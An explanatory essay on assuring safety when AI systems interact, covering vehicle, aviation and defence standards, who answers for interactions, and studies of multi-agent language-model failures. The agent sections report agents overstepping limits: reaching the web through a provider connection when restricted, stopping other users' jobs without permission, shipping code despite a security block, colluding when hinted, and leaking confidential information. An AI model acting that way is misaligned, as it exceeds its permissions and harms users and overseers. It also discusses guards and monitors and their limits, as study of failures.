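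One possible safety criterion is that automated vehicles must cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. Nouri and colleagues cite Philip Koopman and William Widen's objection that this criterion could shift risk onto other road users. The average could improve even if, for example, cyclists were in more danger than before.

ISO published the current edition of ISO 26262 in 2018 and is preparing a third. In its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), the consultancy Omnex expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028. ISO already lists Part 6, on software, as a draft open to its members for comment and voting, although Omnex expects that stage only in late 2027. Part 7, on production and operation, is at an earlier stage, with a working draft listed as ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*.

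UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products. It uses a safety case for the complete product, so it covers more than a standard for one component.

In aviation, a joint committee formed in 2019 by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is still writing guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists two companion reports planned for June 2027, one with supporting information and one on reinforcement learning. A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), finds uncertainty about how to certify such aircraft systems with confidence.

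The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a directive for the ministry's own projects. Its staff must:

- analyse the hazards that AI introduces;
- demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside its operational design domain;
- test both old and new behaviour after an update;
- monitor the AI's performance and surroundings in service.

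The directive allows projects to adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet.

| Document | Scope | Status | Does it reach beyond one product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics in road vehicles | 2018 edition in use, third edition in preparation | No |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate performance without a malfunction | Published in 2022 | Partly; it considers the surroundings and foreseeable misuse of one vehicle system |
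| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI systems in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | No |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for an autonomous product | First published in 2020, revised since | Partly; it covers the whole product in its setting |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft systems and equipment | Consultation in 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 | No; it covers systems and equipment on the aircraft side |
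| JSP 936 | AI in UK defence | In force since November 2024 | Yes, but mostly as a recommendation |

JSP 936 goes furthest. It recognises that AI will always work within a wider system or system of systems, which may contain other AI. But it says only that staff "should" take care that the AI performs as required there, and that risk analyses "should" include the predictable behaviour of whatever the AI interacts with. The directive uses "should" for recommended practice and "must" for compulsory requirements, so a project could meet the compulsory rules in these passages without a full assurance case for the interactions.

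Car software increasingly extends to cloud services, but Nouri and colleagues note that the automotive standards they reviewed do not directly address these services. If remote assistance runs through such a service, the car's safety case can depend on something its main standard barely covers.

Owners outside the safety-critical industries may have no formal assurance case to contribute. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, practitioners in business services mostly described checks that had developed informally. One mid-sized organisation recognised a need for "constant validation" but had no system for it. A financial analyst's team treated AI like a junior developer and compared the answers of several models. These practices may suit office work, but they would give a fire service little to rely on if such a company supplied its route data.

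### Who answers for the interactions

A single operator, a lead integrator, or nobody at all may be responsible for the last row of the table.

| Arrangement | Who answers for the whole | What they can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operator, as at the quarry | The site's owner | Order changes, demand evidence and stop every machine | The owner judges its own work under commercial pressure |
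| Lead integrator, as on a production line | The integrator, with each supplier answering for its own machine | Set interface rules and refuse a machine without adequate evidence | A supplier's warning may not reach the integrator |
| No one, as on city streets | Nobody; each owner answers for its own system | Each owner can change or stop only its own system | Nobody has to look for harmful interactions beforehand |

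Clear responsibility does not guarantee safety. Boeing was responsible for the whole of the 737 MAX, but Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led it to suppress many safety activities. NASA led the space shuttle programme, and some people in its scattered teams and contractors knew before the Challenger disaster of 1986 that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the launch went ahead. Both organisations at least had the authority to act on a warning. In a city, a taxi company that foresees trouble with a competitor's cars may find that there is nobody with that authority to tell.

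JSP 936 requires an analysis of which tasks people and AI perform. The analysis must ensure that there is "no accountability gap", so that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. This approach works best inside one organisation with a chain of command. It is harder to apply when two taxi companies and a power failure together cause a traffic jam, because there may be a named person accountable for each organisation's part but nobody accountable for the jam as a whole.

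### A duty on an integrator or a public authority

One solution is to make an integrator, or a public authority if there is no integrator, legally responsible for the claim about interactions. In the taxi example, that party would collect the modules, compare their assumptions, organise joint exercises and refuse permission if the evidence was inadequate. Each taxi company would remain responsible for the truth of its own module.

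The main argument for this duty is that individual owners have little reason to do the work. If a taxi company pays for more waiting space, most of the benefit goes to the fire service, other drivers and perhaps a competitor. A company that investigates joint failures may also find problems that only others can fix. An authority can require every company to contribute, so none gains by leaving the work to the rest.

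The obvious objection is that neither an integrator nor an authority can see inside the constituents. Owners may hide a module's contents to protect trade secrets, and the ExamAI paper describes the conflict between intellectual property and safety as fundamental. An integrator might be responsible for a network that it can't inspect and that its supplier can retrain at any time.

This objection is more serious for some hazards than for others. An authority needs only two fleet sizes and a street plan to discover that 80 cars will not fit into a street with room for 60. It can discover that both companies use the same perception network if it knows the supplier and version, without access to the network itself. Hazards from learning systems that adapt to one another are harder to assess. An authority can observe how two navigation services respond to a jam today, but without their training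 data and update plans it has little basis for predicting how they will respond next month.

JSP 936 shows how a customer can demand some of this information without seeing the whole design. Every model must come with relevant information, which should include its assumptions, dependencies, and known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have access to what they need. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the ministry's guidance for industry also uses system cards, which describe a system's risks and surroundings. Evidence about the whole system therefore matters to suppliers, as well as a model's test scores.

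The ministry can refuse to buy a product that comes without this information. A city doesn't buy the taxi fleet that uses its streets, so disclosure would have to be a condition of the fleet's licence. An independent assessor could read the confidential modules and tell the authority which assumptions conflict and which suppliers appear in more than one module, without revealing the designs to competitors.

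This would still leave the authority dependent on the assessor's skill and the owners' honesty. It could also turn into paperwork. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes carry out risk management for its own sake, with little effect on the risk. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, notes that without enough assurance, people may adopt a useful system too late as well as too soon. An authority that must answer for every failure but gains nothing from a better taxi service may refuse too often.

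The authority's duty also has to match its powers. An authority that can require joint exercises, obtain incident data and suspend a service can reasonably answer for how it uses those powers, but not for a hidden defect that an owner failed to disclose. If it cannot suspend the taxis, making it responsible for the interactions would give the public someone to blame after a fire engine is delayed, but would do little to prevent further delays.

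## Language-model agents as constituent systems

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, receives the result and then chooses the next action. An agent can produce almost any text and use many tools, so its possible mistakes are harder to list in advance than those of a perception network, which gives one kind of answer through an interface that engineers designed.

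### One product or several systems

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that splits each job among a planner, four programmers and a reviewer, all running on one model with different instructions. The reviewer has no use outside the product, and the company updates all six agents together. By Maier's tests of independence, this is one product with several parts. By contrast, a hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent are constituents of a system of systems when they negotiate a contract, because each also deals with other organisations and each owner can replace its agent's model without asking the other.

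Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, distinguish teams of agents used for convenience from settings that are "multi-agent by necessity". A coding assistant that splits a job among several agents is a case of convenience, because its maker could give the whole job to one agent. Necessity arises when requests come from people who don't know about one another. Somebody would have to gather those requests in one place before a single agent could handle them, which the researchers consider impractical for a codebase with thousands of contributors. The agents of employees at one firm fall in between, because managers could order everyone to use a common coordinator.

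Even a single product can change because of somebody else's update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications rely on another company's model, which that company may change without notice.

### Tool calls, messages and shared memory

A tool call is a request to ordinary software in a fixed format. A booking request, for example, contains a patient number and a date. Tool calls resemble a conventional interface because the software can reject a request with no date. Agents also send one another free-text messages and share memory in files, calendars or notes that several agents can read and change.

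Agents that exchange messages in a fixed format may still interpret them differently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations and held information the others could not see. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6. They could interact only through four tools, which listed other agents, sent messages, waited for replies and submitted the finished work. In one software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the release agent shipped the code anyway. A conventional release system could have stopped the release automatically on that signal, but here the signal was only text in a message.

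Agents also pass on errors as confident text. One agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as not provided, although it had never asked for the report and another agent had it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. They conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol itself performs a check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability because later agents did not check whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal.

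Errors accumulate along a chain of agents. If each of five agents introduces a factual error in 5 per cent of tasks, independently of the others, and nobody checks their work, about 23 per cent of the results contain an error. A check that catches four out of five new errors at each stage reduces this to about 5 per cent.

Whether agents use a shared memory depends heavily on the model. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would coordinate through one without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. In the main experiment, the agents never succeeded jointly without coordinating. An owner who replaced Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 5 could therefore disable a team without changing any interface.

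Using one model for every agent creates a common cause of failure, as with perception systems that share a weakness. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that repeated attempts by one model cannot reduce the failure rate below the rate of failures that the attempts have in common.

### What Cemri and colleagues counted

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 records of runs from seven open-source frameworks, most of them running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general office-style work. Six experts read 150 of the records and derived a list of failure types. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they agreed closely, and OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. The frameworks failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of tasks, but these rates cannot be used to rank them because each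 framework was tested on different tasks.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
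| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not the chance that a run contains each type. Small differences between types mean little, because about one in six of o1's labels disagreed with the experts' labels, and o1 missed about a quarter of the failures the experts marked. Several of the common types, such as repeating steps, can also occur with a single agent. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which clearly require at least two agents, together made up less than 3 per cent of the failures.

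All seven frameworks are single products, so these failures happened even though one developer wrote every agent's instructions. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. It could originally approve a chess program that compiled but broke the rules of chess. Changing the instructions to give the chief executive the last word raised task success by 9.4 per cent, and adding a check against the overall objective raised it by 15.6 per cent. Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone will not remove these failures, and say that high reliability may require improving both the models and the organisation of the team.

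Verification remained a weak point in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94 per cent of failed runs and 50 per cent of successful ones.

### Teams chosen for convenience

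*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on the same computing budget, in 260 configurations. The models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. In financial analysis, average success rose from 35 per cent with a single agent to 63 per cent with a coordinated team, because the team's members could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 57 per cent with a single agent to 17 per cent with a team whose members worked separately. Across all tasks and team types, the average change from using a team was close to zero.

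Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among agents working separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the amount of text in the records. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from about 53 to 63 per cent for the separate agents.

A team of agents makes many calls to a model, so a fair test also gives the single agent several attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine the answers. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design teams automatically, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.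 A vote among five answers from one agent was usually more accurate than the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on a financial task that divides naturally into parts, a team designed by experts gave the best balance of accuracy and cost, except with GPT-4o.

Other results also depend on the model and the task. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents built on Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget, unless the single agents used their context poorly. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite for carefully tuned teams. In *WybeCoder* (2026), dividing a proof-checked programming task into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but not GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus or Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

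### Teams that owners cannot merge

The developer of a single product can respond to these results by using one agent, but independent owners cannot. Losses are larger and more consistent in experiments that imitate the owners' situation.

Mediratta and colleagues wrote 155 pairs of programming requests. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must use the same interface. In contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code, and the obvious solutions conflict, although a joint solution exists. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each of several users an agent and made the agents share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In *Sanzaru* (2026), three agents with different information and tools must defuse a simulated bomb together. All three studies also gave the whole job to a single agent.

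| Study and task | Model | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediratta and colleagues, contradictory requests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
| The same | Average of Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash | 60% | 19% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, complementary requests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Paliskara and colleagues, shared budget (share of the best possible result) | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
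| Paliskara and colleagues, clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| *Sanzaru*, bomb disposal | GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 41% |

In the programming experiment, each agent's code generally passed that agent's own tests, so two owners could each have released a change that worked on its own and together broken the shared product. The agents could not communicate, and adding a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents usually wrote about the right subject, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. The Paliskara et al. teams in the table could already exchange messages. Without a channel, Claude Opus 5 teams reached only 7 per cent of the best possible result on the shared budget.

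Larger teams did worse. In the shared-budget experiment, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In *CooperBench* (2026), another set of programming tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but the service was not dependable for users whose jobs the agents stopped.

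Teams may also fail by doing nothing. In the customer-service tests of *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), teams more often took no action or ran out of steps. One team running on GPT-5 nano improved integrity by cutting wrongful changes to airline bookings from 28 to 14, but its availability fell because 35 more runs ended with no action or ran out of steps.

Clear rules can remove much of the loss. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then instructed every agent to get urgent patients a visit the same day, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent that a single agent achieved without those instructions. A real clinic could put the same rules in its booking system but could not rewrite the instructions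 of its patients' own agents.

### Hazard analysis and safety cases for agents

In the clinic case, an analyst using STPA could list "book the patient today" as a control action and ask what happens when an agent does not provide it. An urgent patient would go without care, so the analyst would derive a safety constraint very close to the instruction that helped.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies STPA to an agent inside an AI company and includes teams, software and other agents among the controllers. It notes that leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. The analysis found causes that an unstructured discussion might miss, though one worked scenario cannot show how often this happens. The paper also cites a Google pilot on the reliability of the company's services,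 in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The defects they found suggested that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

STPA needs a diagram of who can command what, but agents can act outside that diagram. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents with unachievable goals reach the web through a model provider's connection when their own web access was restricted. An analyst who drew only the approved tools would have missed that route. Conventional access controls are therefore part of the analysis, because they restrict agents to the routes shown in the diagram.

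Safety cases face a similar difficulty, since the system may change after engineers have described it. Lee and colleagues explain that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and often have no agreed correct answers to test against. A government that uses AI to evaluate tenders may have to argue that the AI performs no worse than the existing process, which nobody certified. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, and offer reusable templates for recurring problems such as comparison with an uncertified baseline and frequent updates. These types and templates could make cases from different owners easier to compare. However, a template for updates still depends on the model's supplier announcing them. The main example is also a single government system, so it does not test a case with several owners.

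Darius and colleagues look for harm to society that no single agent causes. They draw the agents and their interactions in a diagram language called Agentology and work through imagined scenarios. Besides the trading patterns in the smart grid, they consider agents that develop their own way of communicating, and welfare agents that end up scoring citizens although nobody designed a scoring system.

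The market experiments of Shekkizhar and colleagues give limited support to their scenario of tacit collusion. Some models colluded in almost every market when their instructions included a hint to do so, while others consistently refused. No model colluded without a hint. The results suggest that whether agents collude depends partly on the model, and that a widely used model could spread the same behaviour across a market.

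### Guard the agent or improve the model

Bloomfield and Rushby place systems on a continuum according to how much of the work AI does.

| What AI does | Example | What engineers can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A self-driving car | Conventional engineering around the AI, with guards |
| One main task, with AI developed for it | A logistics system | A known purpose, from which engineers can derive hazards and targets, and external checks |
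| Most functions, through a general-purpose model | A company's customer-service assistant | External checks that probably need AI themselves |
| Nearly everything, through a general-purpose model with prompts and tools | An agent that writes software or handles correspondence | Little, because correctness is hard to specify or check |

They argue that assurance weakens further down the table and that training cannot restore it. A language model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare, and training or better prompts will remove only some of them. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and want regulators to require external monitoring, diverse components, partitions and fail-safe mechanisms.

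The opposing view is that general-purpose models must themselves become trustworthy, because no simple guard can check open-ended output. A braking guard can compare a distance with a limit, but legal advice has no such limit. Bloomfield and Rushby concede the difficulty, describing correctness in such work as "I know it when I see it". In one negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the two sides filed a matching settlement of $24,000 that passed all ten outcome checks, even though the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault. A filter might have caught a copied document, but a paraphrase would have been hard to detect.

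Using a second model as the guard only partly solves this. Bloomfield and Rushby require an AI checker to differ from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable. Engineers can't easily demonstrate greater reliability on tasks without agreed correct answers, and the frequent verification failures in the agent studies give them little reason to assume it.

Conventional checks have worked where they limited what agents could do. In a sealed-bid auction, software awarded the sale to the highest authorised bid, so deceptive agents gained nothing from their messages. In the programming experiment, access to the tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's success on contradictory requests from 62 to 98 per cent when it worked alone. The same tests determined the score, which inflates the result, but it still shows how much a precise check can help.

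External checks therefore deserve priority wherever an agent's output leads to an action that software can limit, such as a payment, a booking or a code release. Where the text itself can cause harm, as with medical advice, much still depends on the model. An owner who can neither check the advice nor show that the model is reliable has no sound basis for calling the service dependable. External checks also let an owner limit the effects of an agent that belongs to someone else. For example, a hospital that cannot retrain its supplier's sales agent can still refuse any order above an agreed price.
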